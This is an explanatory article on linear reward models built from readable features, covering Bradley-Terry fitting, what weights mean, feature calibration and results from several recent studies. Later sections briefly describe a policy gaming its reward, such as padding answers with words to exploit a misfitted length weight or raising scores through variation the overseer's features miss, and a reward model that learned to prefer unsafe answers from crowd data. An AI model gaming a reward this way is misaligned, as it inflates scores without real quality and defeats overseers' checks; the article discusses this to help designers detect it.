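# Linear reward models built from readable features: learning the weights from human feedback and calibrating features so the weights can be compared

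## Reward as a weighted sum of readable features

A reward model is a function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot arm's path across a table, and returns a number, higher for better behaviour. Engineers use these scores to train another system, the policy, to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. The reward model is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell from such a black-box model why one answer scored higher than another. A linear reward model instead scores behaviour on a short list of named, measurable properties, called features. It multiplies each feature's score by a fixed number, the weight, and adds up the results. If the features are accuracy and length, a person can compare the two weights to ask whether accuracy counts for more than length. Whether this comparison is meaningful depends on how accuracy and length were measured,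 which can't be determined from the weights alone.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, and a policy trained on a rough one can maximise it while ruining the egg. A person could judge every attempt instead, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the policy's behaviour and fitted a reward model to those judgements to score the rest.

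Each of their raters watched two clips, one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. In some domains, people found these comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to text when they turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and thirty-six comparisons per ranking.

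The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For two answers A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), it assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The probability that a person picks A over B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts that gap into a probability. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made in the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

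The formula simplifies how people choose in two ways. It implies that raters almost never err when the gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of real people, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The formula also gives everybody the same reward function, so a fitted reward describes the raters' pooled choices even when they disagree. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

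The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant, such as 5, to every reward leaves each predicted probability unchanged, and no comparison could reveal the shift. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, and a reward of 2.8 alone is not enough to judge whether an answer is good. Engineers have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0.

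### The linear form and what a weight means

Nothing so far restricts how the model computes R. A linear reward model restricts it to

R(x) = w1 f1(x) + w2 f2(x) + ... + wn fn(x)

where x is the behaviour, f1(x) is its score on the first feature and w1 is that feature's weight. The gap between two answers then splits into one piece per feature:

R(A) − R(B) = w1 [f1(A) − f1(B)] + ... + wn [fn(A) − fn(B)]

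If A and B have the same score on a feature, that feature adds nothing to the difference between their rewards, so the comparison carries no information about the feature's weight.

Take an invented reward model for an assistant that answers questions:

R = 0.30 × accuracy + 0.002 × words − 1.2 × refusal

Accuracy is a score from 0 to 10 from a judge model, a language model instructed to grade answers. Words is the length of the answer. Refusal is 1 if the answer declines any part of the request and 0 otherwise.

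One more point of accuracy adds 0.30 to the reward, and so do 150 more words, since 0.30 / 0.002 = 150. The ratio of two weights is thus the rate at which one feature can replace the other without changing the reward, and it has units, in this case words per accuracy point. By the same arithmetic, a refusal lowers the reward as much as losing 4 points of accuracy or 600 words.

These rates are constant across each feature's range. Raising accuracy from 2 to 3 adds 0.30 to the reward, and so does raising it from 9 to 10. Likewise, the three-thousandth word changes the reward as much as the thirtieth. A constant rate is probably unreasonable for length, but a designer can fix this by changing the feature instead of the formula, for example by replacing the word count with a score that rises up to 300 words and then levels off. The reward remains linear in the features, but the features themselves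 can be nonlinear functions of what they measure.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of answers. It also does not change the exchange rates between features, because both weights in each ratio are multiplied by the same number. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) assumes that comparisons contain no errors. Under that assumption, only the direction of the list of weights matters, so a model with n features leaves n − 1 numbers to find. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale also affects the predicted probabilities. Doubling all three weights turns a reward gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer from 73% to 88% and so describes a more consistent rater. The overall size of fitted weights therefore reflects how reliably people chose as well as how much they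 cared, and weights from different groups of raters cannot be compared directly.

### From hand-built features to neural networks and back

The linear form entered this field through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working back from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) could give every situation its own reward when there were few situations, but for large or continuous worlds they used a weighted sum of features. According to Shi and Knox, they chose a linear form because it keeps the computation feasible, it generally suffices, and any nonlinearity can go into the features. Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, which complicates every attempt to interpret the weights. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes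 every behaviour optimal.

Highway driving became a standard illustration. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and perhaps prefers the middle lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights, and that engineers tended to adjust such weights by hand until the machine behaved as desired. Their algorithm instead learns from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes features between 0 and 1 and a reward that is linear in them, so the expected total reward of a policy is the weights multiplied by the policy's expected feature totals (with later moments discounted). A policy that matches the expert's feature totals therefore has the same expected reward as the expert's policy, whatever the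 true weights are.

That is a strong guarantee about behaviour, but it doesn't extend to the weights. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, so the fact that a car drives well is not evidence that its weights match the driver's.

Demonstrations can also differ from the behaviour people want. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) cites earlier work in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car that drove as they did, but actually wanted a more defensive one. The paper therefore learns from comparisons between simulated drives, using seven hand-built features that include speed, alignment with the road and distance to other cars. One feature falls off exponentially as the car leaves the centre of its lane, which is an example of building a curve into a feature.

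Hand-coded features only work when someone can write them. Earlier researchers who learned rewards from comparisons assumed the reward was linear in such features, and they studied small problems, such as control tasks with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games for which they had no hand-coded features, so they trained a neural network to compute the reward from the observations. Features are even harder to write for text, because no short program measures whether an answer is accurate. InstructGPT's reward model was a 6-billion-parameter network that took a prompt and an answer and returned one number. It had no readable weights, but it predicted its training labellers' choices 72% of the time, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

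Language models have since made weighted-sum rewards usable for text, because they can score properties that no one could write a program to measure. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to score answers on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and fitted a weight for each feature from human comparisons.

### What feature calibration covers

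Go and colleagues interpret each fitted weight as an indication of how important its feature is for predicting human preference. This interpretation requires comparable feature scores, and they put all their features on a common statistical scale before fitting. Making feature scores comparable is called feature calibration. It has two parts, and a designer can get one right and the other wrong.

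The first is a common range. Accuracy scored from 0 to 10, a word count in the hundreds and a yes-or-no refusal have no unit in common, so a weight per accuracy point can't be compared with a weight per word.

The other part is constant meaning, which requires the same score to stand for the same amount in every case. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that scores its distance from a stove. Two steps away and ten steps away are equally safe when the stove is off, but not when it is on high. Scaling the score to between 0 and 1 sets its range but doesn't correct for this difference. The robot's owner cares just as much about safety in both cases, so Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weight the same and learn a corrected score, which should be equal at any distance from a cold stove. They use the phrase "calibrated features" only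 for this correction, and separately scale scores to between 0 and 1 to keep training stable. Scores for an assistant's answers can have the same problem. An 8 for accuracy on a trivia question may not stand for the same amount as an 8 on a question about drug doses.

Statisticians also use "calibration" to describe predicted probabilities. A reward model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, among all the pairs where it predicts a 70% preference for one answer, people prefer that answer about 70% of the time. This property is useful, but it doesn't make the weights comparable. If someone records length in thousands of words instead of words and multiplies its weight by 1,000 to match, every reward and predicted probability stays the same. The change in weight therefore doesn't affect whether the probabilities are calibrated.

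### Two answers and a puzzle

A user asks the invented assistant whether two medicines are safe together and what dose of each to take. Answer A covers both questions in 200 words, and the judge model gives it 8 for accuracy. Answer B is more careful, has 500 words and gets a 9 for accuracy, but in it the assistant declines to discuss doses.

| Feature | Weight | Score of A | Adds to A | Score of B | Adds to B |
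|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 8 | 2.4 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Words | 0.002 | 200 | 0.4 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Reward | | | 2.8 | | 2.5 |

A wins by 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 57% of raters would choose it.

The weights in this reward model can't be compared directly to find which feature matters most, because the features have different units and ranges. Refusal has the largest weight, four times that of accuracy and 600 times that of length. But raising accuracy from 0 to 10 changes the reward by 3.0, which is more than a refusal can. Between these two answers, length made twice as much difference as accuracy (0.6 against 0.3), although its weight is by far the smallest. If the designer had measured length in thousands of words, its weight would be 2.0, the largest of the three, and neither answer's reward would change.

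## What readable weights let an overseer do, and what they cost in accuracy

A weighted sum can't fit as wide a range of patterns in people's choices as a neural reward model, which can fit almost any. In return, a person should be able to see what the simpler model rewards, find preferences in the data that nobody meant to teach, and correct one by changing a single weight. Fitting a dozen weights should also take far fewer comparisons than training a network with billions of parameters.

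Most of these benefits remain even when the features are too badly calibrated for their weights to be compared. An overseer can read the sign of a weight whatever its unit. Each feature's contribution to the reward gap between two answers is its weight multiplied by the difference in scores, and this product is in units of reward. An overseer can therefore compare the 1.2 that answer B lost by refusing with the 0.3 it gained through accuracy, without any rescaling.

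### Seeing why one answer won

Go and colleagues call their linear reward model a compositional preference model. A judge model scored each answer on 13 features from 1 to 10, with both ends of each scale described in words, and the answer's length was a fourteenth feature. They fitted the weights by logistic regression on the differences between two answers' feature scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

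In one example, a user asks what one can create with the programming language Java. One answer is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". Both get the same readability score, but for factuality the sentence is 1.69 standard deviations above the average answer and "Robots" is 0.57 below it. An overseer might object that people do program robots in Java, so the short answer is unhelpful but not false. With a black-box model, the overseer would see only that "Robots" got a lower total. Here the overseer can connect the objection to the factuality score and check how the judge model handles other one-word answers.

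### Learning from few comparisons

A linear reward model with only fourteen weights should be hard to overfit. To test this, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of reward model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. For the linear models, they used two judge models, GPT-3.5 and Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. The conventional reward model was Flan-T5-XL fine-tuned to output a reward directly.

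The comparison between the two copies of each reward model used best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n answers to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. This stands in for training the policy and takes less compute. The first copy picked the winner, and then both copies scored it. If the first copy had fitted chance patterns in its own training set, it would pick answers that scored well because of those patterns, and the second copy would score them lower. The gap between the two copies' scores grew much more with n for the neural model than for the compositional ones. Compositional models trained on a little over 500 comparisons agreed closely.

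Agreement between copies does not show that either is right, since two models with the same 14 features miss the same things. A reward model that returned the word count would agree perfectly with its copy. In a second experiment, Go and colleagues therefore compared the learned reward with a separate measure of quality. They took a neural reward model trained on a larger and more varied dataset, treated its scores as the true quality of each answer, and used them to label the training comparisons. They then checked whether true quality rose with the learned reward as n grew. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant answers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.997 for the compositional model with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.926 for the one with Flan-T5, and 0.665 for the conventional model. On a second dataset, drawn from Reddit, the correlations were 0.981, 0.928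 and 0.057. Increasing n with the conventional model on the Reddit data brought almost no reliable gain in true quality.

The best-known results are win rates. For each prompt, a small language model generated 16 answers, a reward model picked one, and a judge compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16.

| Reward model that picked the answer | Win rate on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| Neural, trained on larger datasets | 0.829 |
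| 14 features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 |
| 6 features, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.754 |
| 14 features, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 |
| Helpfulness only, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.707 |
| Neural, trained on the same comparisons | 0.588 |

The judge was Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, rather than a person, and Go and colleagues list this among their limitations. They prompted Claude 2 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the compositional model has a feature for each. Part of the advantage may therefore be agreement between two language models that received similar instructions. The 0.810 also comes from a single run, and on the Reddit data the Flan-T5 version's lead over the conventional model (0.580 against 0.564) is smaller than the standard errors.

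Even if Claude 2's verdicts match what people would have said, most of the linear model's gain over the conventional one came from asking a pretrained language model a sensible question, rather than from the weighted sum. The fourteen-feature Flan-T5 model beats the conventional model by 0.154, and a model with helpfulness as its only feature beats it by 0.119. The remaining differences among the Flan-T5 versions are about as large as their standard errors. The neural model trained on larger datasets does better than any of them. On this evidence, the linear form is a good choice when human comparisons are scarce, but its advantage shrinks or disappears when they are plentiful.

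### Finding preferences nobody asked for

Weights fitted to a hand-written list of features can only reveal preferences about those features. If raters dislike refusals but the list has no refusal feature, the weights will not show it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from the data instead.

Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses these differences as features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder has 32 features, and an average pair of answers activates four. Each feature is at first only a column of numbers, so they show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask it to briefly describe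 the difference between the answers. A second language model then checks the description by marking which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. They drop the feature if these marks do not correlate with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

A logistic regression then estimates how each surviving feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, refusing the request lowers the chance by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points raises it by 19. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs behind the refusal feature and found that the refused requests were often toxic and that visitors overwhelmingly chose the chatbot that complied. Raters in HH-RLHF tend to prefer the opposite,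 and going along with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance by 14 points. Developers commonly train on a mixture of the two datasets, which produces a compromise that matches neither group's preferences.

To remove the preference they had found, they reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model on the result. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned from the original data to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and instruction following, did not change measurably. The retrained model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, but a 37-point gain is large for 1,000 reversed labels.

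This result is the strongest evidence that readable features help an overseer, but it supports readable features more than it supports a linear reward. They used the features and weights to inspect the data and then discarded them, and the model they retrained was a neural network with 3 billion parameters. Anyone whose main worry is bad training data can do the same and keep a black-box reward.

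Another of their findings shows how easily a person can misread a weight. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday choices, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points. The examples suggest that these answers lost because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Someone who saw only the weight might conclude that the raters do not care about the environment, although 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The weight correctly describes which answers won in this dataset, but a policy trained on it could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it. An overseer who looked only at the weight would not know whether to worry about this.

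### Changing one weight

Suppose an overseer decides that refusals should count for more and multiplies their weight by c. In a linear model the reward gap between answers A and B then changes by

(c − 1) × w × [f(A) − f(B)]

where w is the old weight and f is the refusal score. Doubling the refusal weight of the invented assistant from −1.2 to −2.4 widens answer A's lead over B from 0.3 to 1.5, and the predicted share of raters who prefer A goes from 57% to 82%. If neither answer refuses, or both do, the gap stays exactly as it was. A neural reward model offers no such guarantee, because a developer has to retrain it on new examples and can only test afterwards what else has moved.

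The guarantee covers the arithmetic, but the feature may still be active where the overseer does not expect it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried the edit on a real system in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They attached it halfway up the network, discarded the layers above, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. They then found the feature whose activity best separated good from bad answers to safety questions, and multiplied its weight by a constant.

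Rewards for good answers to safety questions went up. Other rewards barely changed, even those for bad answers to the same questions, where a side effect was most likely. This is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues changed only one feature, and they present the side effects as plots of reward distributions, without numbers. A distribution can keep its shape while many answers within it change rank, so these plots don't show how many comparisons changed their winner, which an overseer would want to know.

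Their own examples suggest how raising a feature's weight could have unintended effects. A feature that GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" is active on advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on an assistant's stock closing line inviting further questions. Raising its weight would reward that closing line as well as the ethical advice.

### Where the accuracy goes

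Movva and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost by using readable features, because they tested three models on the same human choices: a fine-tuned neural reward model, a linear model on all 1,536 unreadable numbers in the embedding difference, and a linear model on the 32 sparse features. The scores are AUCs, which here means the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5.

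| Dataset | Neural reward model | Linear, full embedding | Linear, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

The readable model's accuracy is on average a little over 0.09 lower than the neural model's, and the gap varies widely across datasets. It is 0.016 on LMArena, which a designer might accept without much thought, but 0.202 on HH-RLHF, where the readable model is not far from guessing.

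The middle column shows that about two thirds of the loss in accuracy comes from replacing a network that reads the whole conversation with a linear model on a fixed embedding of the answers. Reducing that embedding to 32 features with a sparse autoencoder loses only about 0.03 more, and using up to 128 features did not improve the predictions. The missing information probably depends on the prompt. The embedding covers only the answer, but whether an answer is correct or a refusal is justified depends on what the user asked. When Movva and colleagues let the prompt's embedding interact with the answer's, the HH-RLHF figure rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which recovers a small part of the gap.

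These numbers probably understate how far the readable model trails in accuracy. Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, on which the readable model would presumably fall further behind. They did so partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

A judge model that reads both the prompt and the answer can score correctness directly, as in the compositional preference model, and this might close much of the gap. But the improvement then comes from the judge, which nobody can read either. Go and colleagues found that win rates rose steadily as they increased the judge from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The linear model had the same number of weights each time, so the improvement came entirely from better scores. The single-feature model is the extreme case. Its one weight, on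 helpfulness, is perfectly legible, but an overseer learns almost nothing from it because the judge alone determines how helpful each answer is.

The largest version of Zhang and colleagues' model scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every model they compare it with, including GPT-4.1 (72.3) and a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters (72.2). They conclude that a reward model can be readable without losing accuracy. But their two smaller versions score 62.5 and 64.2, below all eight open models in the comparison.

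The bigger reservation is that a linear reward model is readable only if a person can understand its features and there are few enough of them to take in. A weighted sum alone isn't enough, since an ordinary neural reward model also ends in one, taken over thousands of internal numbers. The autoencoder that Zhang and colleagues used has 16 features for every number in the language model's internal state, or about 65,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with up to 192 active for one answer. No person reads 65,000 weights, and many of the features are active so rarely that they have no description. Training also adjusted the network layers beneath the autoencoder, so the preference data changed the feature scores too, and the weights hold only part of what the model learned. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, whose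 features had no meaning to begin with, the score fell only to 68.4.

A designer therefore has to choose how broad the features should be. Broad features such as helpfulness predict preferences well but do little to explain them. Narrow ones such as the number of bullet points are easy to understand and check, but a short list of them misses qualities that depend on the question. The linear form is easiest to justify when raters respond mostly to style and tone, or when there are only a few hundred comparisons to learn from, and hardest to justify when quality depends on correctness that only an expert can judge.

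### Keeping the neural network

A designer who cannot afford the loss can keep the network and add readable features to it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave a reward model four extra inputs: the length of the answer, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and how similar the answer is in meaning to the prompt. If h(x) stands for the network's internal representation of the conversation and f(x) for the four features, the reward has the form

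R(x) = w · h(x) + φ · f(x) + terms that multiply h(x) and f(x) together

Across ten language models on HH-RLHF, the AUC stayed below 0.74 when the reward model used the text alone. With the four features, the best model reached 0.84. The gain is surprisingly large because a network that reads the full text could in principle infer an answer's length or detect a refusal by itself. Others should reproduce the result before a designer relies on it.

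The hybrid is more accurate, but its weights lose much of their meaning. In the pure linear model, one more unit of feature j always adds its weight to the reward. In the hybrid, it adds φj plus an amount that depends on h(x), so a refusal could lower the reward a lot in one conversation and not at all in the next, while φj stays the same. Oprea and Bâra found that their features had weak individual effects and influenced the model through their interactions, so the part of their model that an overseer can read is the less important part. Removing the interaction terms would make the feature's direct effect a constant φj, but if the feature is length, φj still would not measure how much the model rewards it. The network's input also contains the length of the answer, so the network can reward length through h(x), and φj captures only the rest of the effect. An overseer who set φj to zero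 therefore could not conclude that length no longer affected the reward.

The other option is to leave the black-box model alone and explain it afterwards. The overseer scores a large set of answers on readable features, records the reward the network gives each one, and fits a linear regression:

black-box reward ≈ a + b1 f1(x) + ... + bn fn(x)

In *SEAL* (2024), Manon Revel and colleagues regressed the scores of existing reward models on features that developers want to reward and features that should make no difference. They called the resulting coefficients feature imprints. The method doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the reward model unchanged, and an outside auditor who can only query the model can use it. A large coefficient on a feature that should make no difference is a useful warning.

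Although the coefficients resemble the weights of a linear reward model, changing b1 alters only the explanation and not the reward, so an overseer still has to retrain the network to correct an unwanted preference. The coefficients also describe only average behaviour on the sampled answers, and the regression leaves some of the variation in reward unexplained. If readable features account for 60% of the variation, a policy trained against the network can still raise its score through the other 40%, without any change in the features the overseer is watching.

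## Choosing features and checking that their scores mean what their names say

A linear reward model can only reward what its features measure. If the accuracy score actually measures how confident an answer sounds, the weight labelled "accuracy" is a weight on confidence. Before fitting the weights, a designer therefore has to find features that cover what people care about and check that each score measures the property it is named after.

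### Starting from the task's objectives

Even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error. Shi and Knox propose a more orderly process, in which the designer lists everything that seems desirable in the task and keeps asking why each item matters until the answers need no further reason. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and construction saves time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes saves money. Driving safely and smoothly reduces collisions and passenger discomfort. Replacing these six wishes with the four objectives they serve improves the reward, because a feature that penalised toll roads directly would count against a toll road even when it saved more in fuel than the toll cost.

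Each objective then needs a measurable feature. Shi and Knox use trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for collisions, and a satisfaction rating for discomfort. Duration and cost measure their objectives almost directly. Peak acceleration is a much weaker measure of collisions, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also scores badly on it. Shi and Knox suggest splitting an objective that has no good measure into more concrete parts. If the policy could game one measure, they suggest using several, so that gaming them all would require something close to the intended behaviour.

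Their second step shortens the list. The designer draws arrows from causes to effects among the candidate variables and assigns each variable a cost, such as the expense of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The goal is to cover every variable of interest at the lowest total cost. This is equivalent to finding the lowest-cost set of variables that blocks every path from a root cause to a variable of interest, and standard network-flow algorithms solve it exactly.

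Suppose that trip duration and peak acceleration both affect passenger satisfaction, and that nothing else does. Duration, cost and acceleration have no causes in this graph, so the designer has to select all three. Satisfaction is then covered, and the passenger survey can go. Leaving trip cost aside, take these invented numbers:

R = −0.05 × minutes − 0.2 × acceleration + 0.5 × satisfaction

satisfaction = 8 − 0.02 × minutes − 0.6 × acceleration

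Substituting the second line into the first gives

R = 4 − 0.06 × minutes − 0.5 × acceleration

The shorter formula ranks drives in the same order as the longer one, but acceleration's weight has changed from −0.2 to −0.5. An overseer who remembers that acceleration was included as a sign of collisions would misread this weight, because more than half of it now reflects comfort.

The method depends on a causal graph with no missing arrows. If a cold cabin also makes passengers unhappy and nobody drew that arrow, the algorithm will still treat satisfaction as covered. Shi and Knox assume that designers can determine the causal relationships, and they report no experiments, so nobody knows how often people would draw the graph correctly. Doing so seems feasible for driving but is harder for written answers, where it isn't obvious whether clarity causes helpfulness or is part of it.

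### Teaching features with examples and labels

Some properties are easier to show than to define. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach features to a robot arm by moving it. In their main example, a person wants the robot to keep a cup of liquid away from a laptop. The person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, producing a path called a feature trace. The algorithm assumes that the feature's value is highest at the start and never rises along the path, so a trace with 20 positions supplies 190 ordered pairs. Asking the person for a number at every position would take a great many labels, and people are unreliable at giving such numbers.

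The person has to teach each feature separately, with traces that cover varied parts of the space. Such traces are easy to give for distance from an object and harder for something like slowing down near objects. On a physical robot arm, Bobu and colleagues learned features that closely resembled the true ones. Novices in an online simulation could also teach useful features, but the benefit to the final reward was less clear when their traces were noisy.

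For text, designers usually collect labels for the features. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named properties and then computes its output from those predictions alone. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way with ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. Each label records which of two answers does better on one concept. Collecting ten labels for every pair would be expensive on a dataset with about 64,000 prompts, so their algorithm requests only the labels it estimates will be most informative.

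Suppose half of the plausible versions of the model give answer A a 90% chance of being the more helpful one, and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and a single label would be good evidence about which half is right, with an expected gain of 0.53 bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin flip). If every version gave 50%, the average would be the same, but the label would not help to choose between them. Requesting the labels with the highest expected gain improved the concept scores faster than requesting labels at random. Requesting them where the predicted scores had the most variance made no significant difference.

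This is a good way to spend a labelling budget, but the experiment doesn't show that the ten concepts are the right ones. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels in place of people, and Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a linear combination of those labels. The concepts explain the preferences by construction, so a missing concept, such as humour, could not have reduced the model's accuracy.

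Their training method also creates a risk. The model learned the concepts and the preferences together, with equal emphasis, so the preference data could shape the concept scores. A score called "readability" can then absorb other information that helps predict choices. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to such leakage. A designer can keep preference data from leaking into the feature scores by fixing those scores before any of that data comes in.

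### Letting a language model propose the list

All of these methods need someone to think of the features. Movva and colleagues avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) prompts language models instead. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five features that distinguish it. The pipeline groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and has GPT-4o mark each feature as true or false for each text. It then builds the list one feature at a time, adding the feature that most helps a second language model predict the texts from their descriptions.

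Bravansky and colleagues ranked the features without using human preferences, which they see as protection against copying the biases in those preferences. They compared their lists with the fourteen features that Go and colleagues had written by hand. For each list, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on every feature, and they learned the weights by regression. The table shows the share of human choices that each model predicted correctly.

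| Features | HH-RLHF | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by hand | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

On HH-RLHF, fifty automatic features do slightly worse than fourteen that a person wrote. That is a good result for a method that needs no human effort, but a list of fifty is much harder to read. On the Reddit data, the automatic list matches the manual one at fourteen features and does better at fifty. The pipeline chooses features that help to reconstruct a text, and many of these have little to do with quality. For example, knowing that a text is a recipe makes its words much easier to predict but doesn't show whether the recipe is good.

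The features the method misses are more worrying than the extra ones it includes. The pipeline drops any feature that is true of fewer than 5% of texts. If one answer in fifty contains dangerous medical advice, the pipeline removes the feature for it before selection begins, though a safety team would want that feature most. Bravansky and colleagues also drew their 1,000 sample texts per dataset only from answers that raters had preferred, so faults that mostly occur in rejected answers may never have been proposed as features. A designer could fix both problems by adding rejected answers and lowering the threshold, though this would require more calls to the language model. It would be safer still to write the features for rare but serious faults by hand and use automatic discovery to find the ones nobody thought of.

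### How a missing feature changes another feature's weight

When a feature is missing, the fitted weights of related features change to make up for it. Suppose raters like thorough answers, scored from 0 to 10, and slightly dislike extra words:

R = 0.4 × thoroughness − 0.001 × words

In the recorded comparisons, longer answers are usually more thorough. Each extra 100 words comes with another 0.5 points of thoroughness, or 0.005 points per word. The designer has no thoroughness feature and fits a weight for words alone. The result is approximately

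−0.001 + 0.4 × 0.005 = +0.001

When thoroughness is missing from the model, the fitted weight on length is length's own weight plus thoroughness's weight multiplied by the amount thoroughness rises per unit of length. This is exact if thoroughness always rises with length at that rate. If the relationship is looser, a Bradley-Terry fit usually gives a number somewhat closer to zero. Here the sign has changed from negative to positive, so someone reading the weights would conclude that raters enjoy long answers.

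No comparison in this dataset would reveal the mistake. An answer with 300 more words typically scores 1.5 points higher on thoroughness, so the raters' reward rises by 0.3 (0.6 for thoroughness minus 0.3 for length), and the fitted model also gives 0.3. But if a policy trained on the fitted reward learns to add 300 words of padding, the fitted reward still rises by 0.3 while the raters' reward falls by 0.3.

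The arithmetic is the same as when satisfaction dropped out of the driving reward, but that removal was harmless because rough driving causes discomfort however the car changes its behaviour. Length and thoroughness only happened to be correlated in answers by writers who weren't trying to raise a score. Before leaving out a feature, a designer should ask whether the policy could change the remaining feature without changing the omitted one.

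Adding a thoroughness feature solves the problem only if some comparisons include a long, shallow answer or a short, thorough one. Otherwise the data cannot separate the weights for length and thoroughness. Even with such comparisons, if the judge model's thoroughness scores are noisy, the length weight will still partly reflect thoroughness. Noisy scores for one feature can therefore distort the weights of others, so the checks below matter for every weight in the model.

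### Which way a score runs, and whether it keeps rising

The easiest mistake is to get a score's direction wrong. A toxicity score of 9 could reasonably mean either a very toxic answer or a very clean one. The fit won't reveal a mix-up, because replacing a score f with 10 − f changes the sign of the fitted weight but leaves every reward difference the same. The model predicts choices equally well, but anyone who has the direction wrong will misinterpret the weight.

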